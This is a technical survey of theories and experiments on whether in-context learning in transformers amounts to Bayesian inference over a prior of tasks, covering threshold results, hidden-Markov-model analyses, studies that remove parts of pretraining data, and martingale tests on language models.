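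Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. If the list is short, the loss term soon overtakes the penalty, and the network begins to memorize. The change comes at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A longer list raises $\Delta K$, because there is more to store, and lowers $\Delta L$, because the two predictors make more similar forecasts. Both effects delay memorization, and the exponent magnifies them. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of $\Delta K$ to $\Delta L$ would quadruple $N^*$. In an experiment where a network infers the mix of colours in an urn from a sequence of balls, Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that $N^*$ grows faster than the number of tasks.

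The model fit well when Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on urns, linear regression and a classification problem, in 72 configurations with 11 training runs each. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average, including conditions not used to fit it. It also offers a reason why Raventós and colleagues' smaller network had a lower threshold. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased.

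The two groups disagree about what happens with a long task list if training continues indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues expect a network above the threshold to keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to turn away from it eventually, because their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks approached both predictors over 100,000 steps but approached the memorizing one faster. They did not train the networks long enough to see the turn. Their evidence is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured, since a network can approach two predictors at once, so the dispute is about extrapolation. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the turn could take practically forever when $\Delta L$ is tiny.

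Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that whether this makes the networks Bayesian depends on which assumptions we grant. Their learner is Bayesian given a preference for simplicity, whose strength they estimated from the networks. That would be close to circular if the model did not also predict behavior in new conditions. The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the account. In three classification configurations, the compressed sizes did not explain why networks memorized short lists, so they had to multiply the size of the generalizing code by five. They also fitted the model only on sequences from listed tasks, so it does not directly cover predictions for new tasks.

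### Exact results for linear attention

Lu and colleagues set out to explain the threshold mathematically, using a single layer of linear attention. They drew $k$ tasks from a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and calculated the error in a limit where the number of tasks and the prompt length grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of pretraining sequences grows in proportion to $d^2$. They measured reliance on the list as the error on new tasks minus the error on listed tasks, which is zero for ridge regression.

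The result is simplest when prompts are long and pretraining data are plentiful. If labels are free of noise and have variance 1, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=\begin{cases}1-k/d & \text{if } k<d,\\ 0 & \text{if } k>d.\end{cases}$$

With $k = 25$ tasks in $d = 100$ dimensions, the gap is 0.75, and it falls to zero once $k$ reaches $d$. With shorter prompts and less data, the transition is smoother, and for long lists the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/k$. For the finite-list predictor to close the same gap, the number of tasks must grow exponentially with $d$.

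This result has the same general shape as the one Raventós and colleagues found, but probably a different cause. In eight dimensions, linear attention makes the transition at about eight tasks, while the deep transformer needed more than 16,000. Lu and colleagues' linear attention produces forecasts that are at most quadratic in the labels, so it cannot compute the exponential weights of the finite-list predictor. The list can affect its forecasts only through summary statistics such as the covariance of the tasks, which is zero in some directions when there are fewer than $d$ tasks. A deep transformer can learn both predictors, so its threshold is the point where it switches from one to the other.

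Lu and colleagues also trained small two-layer softmax transformers and found a transition at or slightly below $k=d$. This suggests that the threshold depends heavily on how much a network can memorize. In their setting, models train repeatedly on a fixed dataset, and the error peaks when the number of sequences is close to the number of trainable parameters. They doubt that this peak would occur in language models, which see most of their data only once. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree closely with the formulas.

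### Finite lists of document types

For text, the list must contain sources that produce tokens instead of regression weights. Xie and colleagues used hidden Markov models, in which the probabilities of the next hidden state depend only on the current state, and the probabilities of each token depend only on the state that emits it. The generator first draws a concept $\theta$ from the prior for each document. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving between hidden states for the whole document.

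In the biography example, the hidden state could record which person the text is about and which kind of fact comes next. One concept orders the facts as name, nationality, then occupation, while another might order them differently. A reader who has seen part of a document can infer the concept from the order of the facts and use it to predict what comes next.

A few-shot prompt strings together short pieces from one concept, $\theta^*$, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. After $n$ examples, the posterior odds of a rival concept $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ are

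$$\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ settles below zero, the rival's odds shrink exponentially. In an ordinary inference problem this would follow automatically, but here the unnatural jumps between examples could happen to favour a rival. Xie and colleagues therefore require the concept to be *distinguishable*. For every rival $\theta$,

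$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Each example has $k$ tokens, and the left side adds up the average evidence these tokens provide for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right side bounds the error from the jumps. Its first term is large if some states are very unlikely to begin a document, and its second term is large if concepts differ greatly in how often they produce delimiters.

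Suppose each token provides 0.7 nats of evidence on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the two error terms add up to 5 nats. A ten-token example then provides 7 nats, 2 more than the error terms, so in the long run each further example divides the rival's odds by at least $e^2$, or about 7.4. A five-token example provides only 3.5 nats, which is less than the error terms, so the theorem guarantees nothing, however many examples the prompt contains.

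When the condition holds for a concept on the list, accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows, though the predicted probabilities may still be inaccurate. The theorem also requires examples to begin roughly as text usually continues after a delimiter.

The length of the list has little effect on how many examples the prompt needs. With $M$ equally likely concepts and a surplus of 2 nats per example, the combined odds of all the rivals after $n$ examples are roughly $Me^{-2n}$ at most, so going from a thousand concepts to a million adds only three or four examples. The distance between concepts matters much more, and a longer list usually contains concepts that are closer together. If concepts vary continuously, some rivals are always too close to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the condition. For such cases, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the possible loss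 of accuracy shrinks roughly as $1/k$. Concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions, so confusing them does limited harm.

### Experiments on a small artificial corpus

Xie and colleagues tested these ideas on GINC, a synthetic corpus with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table maps each combination to a token. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the concept determines how the property changes. The correct answer to a prompt is always the most probable token, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

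Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length, as the theory predicts. The following accuracies are for prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, for three vocabulary sizes. (The LSTM is an older kind of network, which reads a sequence one token at a time.)

| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
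| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the problem easier because fewer hidden states share a token. With 50 tokens, the LSTM had a loss of 1.35 on held-out documents, slightly worse than the 1.33 of the two larger transformers, but it did more than ten points better on prompts. This fits the earlier observation that errors after rare contexts hardly affect the loss. Few-shot prompts are rare contexts in GINC, so two models can fit the documents about equally well and still perform very differently on prompts.

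Three changes to the data stopped in-context learning. When the documents came from a single concept, additional examples did not improve accuracy. Documents with random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, did not produce in-context learning either. This result supports the claim that models learn to infer a concept because concepts persist through a document. A model trained on the usual five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones.

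The failure on new concepts is what we would expect from a finite-list predictor. But five concepts is a very short list, and Raventós and colleagues' networks also failed on new tasks when their lists were short. The experiment therefore doesn't tell us whether a model trained on thousands of concepts would generalize. (Later synthetic languages have many more.)

The order of the examples also mattered. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy within a set varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists sensitivity to order among the facts about language models that no existing theory explained, including its own and that of Xie and colleagues. For regression, order does not affect the finite-list predictor, which uses only sums of squared errors, but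 the exact posterior for a hidden Markov model can depend on order because each jump starts where the previous example ended. Some of the variation in GINC could therefore be correct inference, and comparing the network with the exact posterior on the same 24 orders would show how much.

Xie and colleagues also tested the prediction about length on GPT-3, using short passages from LAMBADA. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200–300 characters and 70.7% with five of 500–600 characters. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of the longer prompt did not improve accuracy (69.6%), but using ten different short examples did (71.4%). The differences are in the predicted direction but too small to be strong support.

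### What would M be for the web?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose $M$ before generating the data. For a web corpus, $M$ depends on what counts as a task. Each document could be its own task, which would put $M$ in the billions, with nearly every task appearing once. Counting genres such as biographies, recipes and court rulings would give a far smaller number. Counting named jobs such as translation and summarization would give another number and leave most text unclassified. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort a corpus into tasks or measure its diversity.

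Better data would not settle the question, because the same distribution over sequences can correspond to different values of $M$. Han and colleagues point out that a finite number of hidden Markov models can be combined into one. For example, a mixture of two coins, one of which lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, is a list of two tasks, but it is also a single hidden Markov model with two states, which starts in one of them at random and never leaves. Conversely, we could divide the flips of a fair coin into two tasks, "sequences that begin with heads" and "sequences that begin with tails".

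A stationary source that runs forever divides in exactly one way into *ergodic* components, each of which has the same long-run frequencies on every run. If each component counts as one task, the fair coin is one task and the two-coin mixture is two. Xie and colleagues' assumptions have a similar effect. They require the prompt's concept to allow every move between hidden states, so the combined model can't be a single concept. But web documents are finite, and if they are 500 words long, a source that changes subject every 100,000 words is almost impossible to tell apart from a mixture of sources that never change.

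The choice affects what theorists can prove, even where it doesn't change the predictions. Han and colleagues use a combined model in which a new task can begin after any delimiter. Their distinguishability condition requires the openings of any two tasks to differ by more than $\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon_r\epsilon_d}$ nats, where $\epsilon_r$ is a lower bound on the probability of the delimiter and $\epsilon_d$ is a lower bound on the probability of moving to any given task's starting state. With $M$ tasks, $\epsilon_d$ cannot exceed $1/M$, so each example must provide more than $\ln M$ nats of evidence (13.8 for a million tasks). In Xie and colleagues' mixture, the examples in a prompt together have to overcome that amount only once.

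If $M$ has no natural value, the threshold result is affected most. We can't determine whether the web contains more or fewer than $2^{15}$ tasks, and even a correct count would mean little, because the threshold changes with the network and the dimension of the problem. The distinction between memorizing and generalizing also becomes unclear, because almost every prompt involves a new task if we count each document as a task, but none does if we count the whole web as one. Wurgaft and colleagues' penalty depends on the size of the list, so it has no definite value either.

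Counting tasks may be the wrong approach. In Lu and colleagues' model, a million tasks that point in nearly the same direction help less than a hundred that span the space. The important factors in that model are how much the tasks differ and whether new tasks resemble combinations of old ones. Applying this idea to text requires a measure of how similar two tasks are, such as how much practice on one improves prediction on the other. Researchers can measure this in a real corpus without first deciding how many tasks it contains.

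## Does web text contain anything like a task distribution?

If we are free to choose the tasks, any probability distribution over documents is a mixture of them. Give every possible document $d$ a task of its own that produces $d$ and nothing else, and make the prior probability of that task equal to the probability of the document:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_d \xi(d)\,\mathbf 1[x=d].$$

A Bayesian reader with this prior starts with every document as a candidate, discards those that don't match the text so far, and predicts the next token from the rest. Its forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, so it is Bayes-optimal. Any text is therefore a mixture of tasks, so the claim that web text is one gives no information about the web.

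The claim that web text contains a task distribution is meaningful only if we limit what counts as a task, and theories of in-context learning need at least four limits. Tasks must *recur* across documents, because a model can't reuse what it learned from a task that occurs only once. They must *persist* within a context, so that early tokens are evidence about later ones. They must be *simpler* than the documents they explain. And they must *cover* the tasks users pose, or close relatives of them. Giving each document its own task satisfies only persistence. Treating the whole web as one task makes recurrence and persistence trivial, but that task is as complicated as the web, and there is nothing left to infer about it from a prompt.

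We can measure simplicity in bits. Take 1,000 sequences of 100 coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. Listing every sequence as its own task takes 100,000 bits, one for each flip. If the two coins are the tasks, each sequence takes one bit to identify its coin and about 72 bits to record its flips, because flips this lopsided compress well. The total is about 73,200 bits, plus a few for the two biases. This saving reflects structure in the data, since no such division would save anything if all the coins were fair.

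### When a hidden variable has to exist

For one kind of data, the hidden variable does not depend on a modeller's taste. A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Under a uniform prior over coin biases, for example, two heads and a tail have probability 1/12 in any order. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws from a common distribution:

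$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is also unique. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep de Finetti* that a next-token predictor that fits exchangeable data perfectly produces the posterior predictive for $\theta$, even if nobody put a $\theta$ into the data. The theorem derives the task from a symmetry we could check, whereas most theory of in-context learning assumes the task. It also rules out the mixture in which each document is its own task, since a fixed document does not have the same distribution at every position.

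The sequence has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and we draw both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the colours never match, whereas if each draw were independently red with probability $\theta$, they would match with probability $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2$, which is at least 1/2.

Ordered text violates the assumption of exchangeability more severely. "The dog bit the postman" is far more probable than "the postman bit the dog", and most other arrangements of those words are not sentences. The examples in an ideal few-shot prompt are exchangeable, as are the input-output pairs in a regression sequence, so de Finetti's theorem fits the prompts that theorists study much better than the text language models learn from.

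Zhang and colleagues argue that order matters little to some aspects of text, such as the items in a list of fruit or the topic of a document. They trained a small transformer on artificial documents, each made of 100 words drawn in no particular order from a mixture of five topics. In the easiest setting, a linear readout of its activations identified the main topic of 83% of documents, compared with 87% for the topic model that served as a ceiling. They also decoded topic mixtures from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which had trained on ordinary text. Topics recur, persist and compress the text, so this is good evidence that text contains some hidden variables of the same general kind as tasks. But a topic specifies much less than a task does. Knowing that a page is about hurricanes leads us to expect the word "winds", but it doesn't give us a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

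The closest counterpart to de Finetti's theorem for ordered sequences is the unique division of a stationary source into ergodic components. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, Dębowski (2017) imagines picking a random book from a library and counting words such as "bijection" and "fossil". Their frequencies depend on the book, and presumably would however long the book was. If so, language has more than one ergodic component.

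A single text cannot establish this, however. In one of Dębowski's artificial sources, each token consists of a number $k$ and a bit $Z_k$, and the bit is the same whenever $k$ comes up. A reader gradually learns the bits. If the source draws new bits for every text, they are a hidden task. If the same bits apply to all texts, there is only one source, and the bits are facts about the world. The two cases look the same within one text, so evidence for tasks has to come from comparing texts.

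Predictions that improve with context do not show that web text contains a task distribution. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on a source that always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s. This source has a single ergodic component, so there is no task to infer, yet the loss fell as the context grew because a longer context gave more information about the current position in the pattern. For language models, the loss falls roughly as a power of the context length. Riechers and colleagues note that either a continuous range of hidden sources or the nested structure of a single grammar can produce such a curve.

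### Sorting the web

Several recent projects have classified web text on a large scale, but they label documents rather than tasks. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) observe that there are exponentially many ways to partition a corpus; sorting by website, for instance, would give millions of groups. They settled on 24 topics and 24 formats and trained classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of it, product pages 11.5%, comment sections 8.3% and tutorials 3.6%.

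Format is closer to a task than topic is, because the layout of a tutorial or a glossary constrains how the text continues. But when Wettig and colleagues used an unsupervised algorithm to find 24 clusters, the clusters followed topic much more than format, so the groups that are easiest to find in web text are not the ones that in-context learning requires. The clusters' agreement was 0.46 with topic and 0.13 with format, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

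The shares also depend on developers' choices. A popular filter for educational value raises encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% of the corpus to 15.2% and cuts product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%. The mixture predicted to work best depends on the test. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, it had six times the usual share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it had nearly six times the usual share of tutorials. So each filtered version of the web has its own corpus prior.

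*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, extends this kind of labelling to 24 trillion tokens, with twelve categories covering topic, format, complexity and quality. Neither project counts passages from which a reader could learn a rule, and a label for a whole page can't show how many such passages the page contains.

### Translation as a test case

Translation is easier to count, since software can detect two languages side by side. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports a search for translations that nobody had deliberately included in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Briakou and colleagues labelled each token by language and kept passages with sizeable runs of both English and one of 44 other languages. They split these passages into sentences and used a neural network to convert each sentence into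 a vector that represents its meaning regardless of language. They then paired sentences whose vectors were close.

About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair, for a total of more than 30 million pairs. To check their quality, Briakou and colleagues trained a French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard dataset.

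Translation therefore recurs in web text, and users ask for it. But the translation pairs rarely look like a few-shot prompt. Most were spread across paragraphs without a regular layout. A search for sentences preceded by common labels such as "French:" or "Traduction:" found 4,318 cases, or roughly one for every 7,000 pairs.

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models on data with the same proportions and replaced the training examples that contained translations (0.5% of the total) with other bilingual text. These are the average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian. The scores for translation out of English use chrF, which compares characters instead of words.

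| Model and direction | Examples in prompt | All data | Without translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, into English (BLEU) | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1B, into English (BLEU) | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 1B, out of English (chrF) | 0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| 1B, out of English (chrF) | 5 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| 8B, into English (BLEU) | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8B, into English (BLEU) | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 8B, out of English (chrF) | 0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |
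| 8B, out of English (chrF) | 5 | 47.7 | 44.7 |

Removing translations from the training data lowered the 1B-parameter model's scores for translation into English by 7.4 BLEU points without examples and 5.9 with five. The effect on in-context learning was clearer in translation out of English, where five examples improved the 1B model by 15.2 points if it had trained on translations, but by only 2.3 if it had not. Five examples helped the 8B model about equally in both cases (26.2 and 27.0 points). The larger model may have learned more from the remaining bilingual text, or from translations that the search missed.

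In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but distinguished between kinds of bilingual documents. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents were bilingual. Without them, the average BLEU score with five examples in the prompt fell from 22.3 to about 10. Restoring only the documents with parallel translations, a seventh of the bilingual ones, brought the score back above 20. Restoring only the documents that switch between languages without translating left it below 14, although there were five times as many of them. Many of the parallel documents were theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionary pages or travel listings.

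Models trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time when asked for it, compared with 87% for models trained on everything. When they did write German, it scored 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4. The low rate of German output is at least partly a failure of task inference, because the models did not act on what the prompt required. The low scores reflect a lack of knowledge about which words correspond. In a real model, the ability to infer the task and the knowledge needed to perform it can come from different parts of the data, whereas deleting a task from a theoretical prior removes both.

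The order of the training data also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model given all its parallel text at the beginning of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely after that text ended. A prior over tasks cannot represent this effect because it describes how common a task is, not when it appeared in training.

### Parallel structures

Most text contains no named task, but it may still provide practice in picking up patterns. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same context window that follow the same template, so that learning one helps to predict the other. In a medical abstract, for example, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes shortly before "Infant mortality in 2013". A reader who has seen the first phrase end with a year has some reason to expect the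 second to end with one too.

Their method of detection needs no list of templates. It treats a phrase as a context $c$ and a final token $x$. Starting from a trained model with weights $w$, it takes one small training step on the earlier phrase $(c_f,x_f)$, which gives new weights $w_f$. The strength of the parallel with a later phrase $(c_l,x_l)$ is

$$\alpha=\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_l\mid c_l)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_l\mid c_l)},$$

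where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the model's probabilities with weights $w$ and $w_f$. A positive value means that the step improved the prediction of the later token. To save computation, Chen and colleagues took each step on 128 earlier phrases at once, so they could locate the region of text that helped but not the exact phrase.

Chen and colleagues replaced the final token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognizing palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin above chance, was on average 51% lower than after continued training on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens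 lowered it by only about 2%. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, models trained on the two kinds of altered text performed almost equally well, so the models could still do the tasks but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

Simple repetition explains only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues left pairs ending in the same two tokens intact, accuracy still fell by 38%. Damaging tokens that depended on distant context but belonged to no parallel structure lowered accuracy by 17.5%. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so parallels extend well beyond a single sentence.

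These experiments used continued pretraining, so they do not show how the ability first arises. GPT-2 could already learn from prompts, and the altered text made it partly unlearn this. The random tokens also added evidence against patterns. They appeared exactly where a pattern would have continued, so a Bayesian reader of the altered text would conclude that patterns are a poor guide to what comes next. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss would have been a gentler test, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, it would have left the existing ability in place. The 51% figure therefore probably overstates what a model would lose if parallel structures were merely absent. The drop in ability was also smaller in larger models, at about 52% with 345 million parameters and 38% with 1.6 billion.

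### What co-occurrence can teach

Some apparent in-context learning requires even less structure. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) studies continuous bag of words, a model that predicts a missing word from the other words in a sentence and ignores their order. Suppose each training sentence contains one country, its capital and some filler words, and the prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with another country. Wibisono and Wang prove that a model trained with squared error gives the right capital as long as the prompt is not too long. With ten countries, eight-word sentences and an unlimited supply of filler words, the model succeeds on prompts with up to six examples.

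The examples don't help the model here. It predicts the last country's capital because the two occurred together in training, and a longer prompt only weakens that association until the model predicts a filler word. Large models may use a similar shortcut. Given six examples, Llama 2 named the capital correctly for 96% of countries whose capital is their largest city but for 58% of the others, which fits a broader pattern of better performance on frequent terms.

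Examples become useful once a country can be paired with two things, such as its capital and its currency. If each training sentence contains two pairs of the same kind, capitals in the prompt make another capital more likely than a currency. If sentences contain at most one pair, and the filler words are the same for both relations, accuracy is about 50%. It rises to 100% when the filler words differ enough to show which relation applies. A model can learn to choose between tasks only if something in its training contexts identifies the task, which is a simple case of the persistence requirement.

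Other tasks depend on order. A one-layer network without positional information must treat "a b c" and "b a c" alike, so it cannot always continue such sequences correctly when the next token should repeat the first. In experiments it scored 30%, against 100% with positions. Patterns also have to stay intact. Wibisono and Wang trained networks on sequences such as "a b a c d c", where every third token repeats the one two places earlier, and tested them on new pairs of letters. A block of three irrelevant tokens between the two groups of three did not reduce accuracy in the best configuration. A single irrelevant token placed at random, which often broke up a group, reduced accuracy to zero.

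In-context learning also failed in two other cases where the training data looked helpful. Networks trained only on groups like "a b a" did not continue the pattern "a b b, c d d, e f" with another "f". And when every training sentence began with one member of a pair and ended with the other, the networks could not complete prompts that put the two members next to each other. The loss alone does not determine what a network does with prompts that never occur in training, but transformers with one and five layers scored at most 1% on these. The networks failed in this second case because the training data did not cover the prompt's layout, even though the pairs were very simple and recurred in a great many sentences.

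These are toy corpora, and Wibisono and Wang do not claim that transformers rely on co-occurrence. They trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences about countries. It scored at most 34% on capitals, which could appear anywhere in a sentence, and between 77% and 100% on Olympic country codes, which always came directly after the country.

### A diffuse prior or relabelled regularities?

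There are two ways to read this evidence. Web text may contain a distribution over tasks, spread thinly through documents written for other purposes. Or it may contain only local regularities, such as lists, repeated phrases and matching clauses, and theorists call whichever regularity a prompt uses a "task". As with the number of tasks, no amount of text can settle which reading is right. Tests of how trained models behave can't settle it either, because a model may act as if it had a prior over tasks regardless of the process that produced its corpus. However, the two readings suggest different results when researchers change the corpus.

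If tasks are separate items in a prior, removing one should damage that task and spare most others. Shao and colleagues found this for translation. Accuracy on questions that cross languages fell by less than 10% in one test and not at all in another, and reasoning scores barely changed. If a model instead acquires a general habit of using context from many kinds of regularities, removing some of them should damage many tasks. Chen and colleagues found this. When they disrupted the other parallels but left repetitions intact, accuracy at copying a string fell by 82%, although the text still contained plenty of copying.

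The two results are compatible, because translation requires knowledge that few other documents supply, whereas copying requires almost none. Knowledge of how to do a particular task seems to come from identifiable documents, much as a task prior would suggest. The ability to adapt to a prompt seems to have a broader source, which fits the second reading better. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) also supports that reading, since it reports in-context learning in models trained on genomes, which were not written to pose or demonstrate tasks.

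Each regularity can still legitimately be treated as a small task, but the resulting prior looks very different from the ones in regression theory. Chen and colleagues' parallels include a pronoun followed by a verb, a way of laying out dates, and a basketball player followed by a position. Several of them can apply to the same paragraph and stop applying a few lines later, while a regression prompt keeps one weight vector throughout.

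## Do language models behave as if they held a prior over tasks?

Any model's behaviour fits the trivial prior in which each document is its own task, so the question is informative only for a simpler prior, such as a distribution over the biases of a coin. Researchers can test for such a prior without seeing the training corpus or knowing which biases the prior gives the most weight.

### What a fixed prior implies for coin flips

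A Bayesian reader who doesn't know a coin's bias, but is sure that it never changes, treats the flips as exchangeable. Such a reader's forecasts do not drift when the reader adds invented flips to the record. Under a uniform prior, the forecast of a head after one head is 2/3. Suppose the reader draws a second flip from this forecast and treats it as real. It is a head 2/3 of the time, which raises the next forecast to 3/4, and otherwise a tail, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is

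$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23,$$

the same as before. This is the *martingale property*: given the flips so far, the forecast for the next flip equals the forecast for any later one,

$$p(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k.$$

An invented flip holds no information about the coin, so it should not move the forecast on average.

This reader also ignores the order of the flips, and its uncertainty about the bias shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the posterior standard deviation is 0.14 after 10 flips and 0.05 after 100.

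A forecaster can have one of these properties without the others. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that ignoring the order of the context does not guarantee the martingale property. Suppose a rule gives heads a probability of 0.9 when heads are ahead, 0.1 when tails are ahead and 0.5 when they are level. It ignores order, but after one head, adding a flip drawn from its own forecast lowers that forecast from 0.9 to an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. A rule that moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each new result has no such drift on average, but it gives recent flips more weight than old ones. Its uncertainty also doesn't keep shrinking, because each new flip moves the forecast by the same fraction however many flips came before.

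### Tests with invented data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion parameters each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in fewer conditions, GPT-4. In the first experiment, the prompt stated that coin flips were independent with a fixed unknown bias, then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The model continued the list 200 times. The second experiment used draws from a Gaussian with unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the third used invented patient records in which a disease affected 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one.

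The statistic $T_1$ measures drift by subtracting the average of the second half of a continuation from the average of the first half. $T_2$ measures whether an invented value is more closely related to its neighbour than to values further along. Both should be near zero, and Falck and colleagues compared them with the range containing 95% of results from a reference Bayesian model. $T_3$ measures uncertainty by estimating the bias separately from each continuation and taking the spread of the middle half of these estimates.

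In the coin-flip experiment, most models stayed within the expected range when the continuation was half as long as the list in the prompt, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the continuation was twice as long as the list, and at ten times the length, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards one of the two outcomes. In the Gaussian experiment, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the true mean was −1, though many passed the shorter tests when it was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. As the list of flips grew, uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would under Bayesian inference, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

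Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do falsify exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but the test is strict. With 200 continuations of 100 flips from a fair coin, sampling noise in $T_1$ is only about ±0.014, so a drift of 1.5 percentage points counts as a violation. Small errors also accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would go wrong in 39% of continuations of 50 flips and in nearly all continuations of 1,000. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations for a similar reason.

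One failure is too large to dismiss in this way. GPT-3.5's Gaussian samples had a variance of 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian reader's forecasts should have a variance above 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise, so no prior over the mean can produce 0.71.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall and were the only models with instruction tuning, which is further training on how to respond to requests. The argument linking next-token training to the posterior predictive doesn't cover that stage, so their failures provide little evidence about the corpus prior. Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences from coins with uniformly distributed biases. It then passed more of the checks but not all of them, so a suitable training distribution was not enough to make this network exactly Bayesian.

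### What does sensitivity to order cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and ask how much log loss the departures cost. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

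$$\mathbb E_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

The extra loss from using a single order is $J$. Suppose that the Bayesian forecast of a head is 0.7, and that a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for the other. The average of the two equals the Bayesian forecast, so the first term on the right is zero, and $J$ is 0.036 bits. Even a perfect forecaster would lose 0.88 bits on average on this flip. A large disagreement between orders can add very little to the loss that pretraining minimizes.

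Order had little effect on MMLU, where the prompts had eight worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.9% on average with a single random order and 70.1% when Chlon and colleagues averaged its predictions over 16 orders. The probability it gave to the correct answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points between orders. Order mattered more when the prompt contained evidence passages for answering a question. Averaging then reduced log loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

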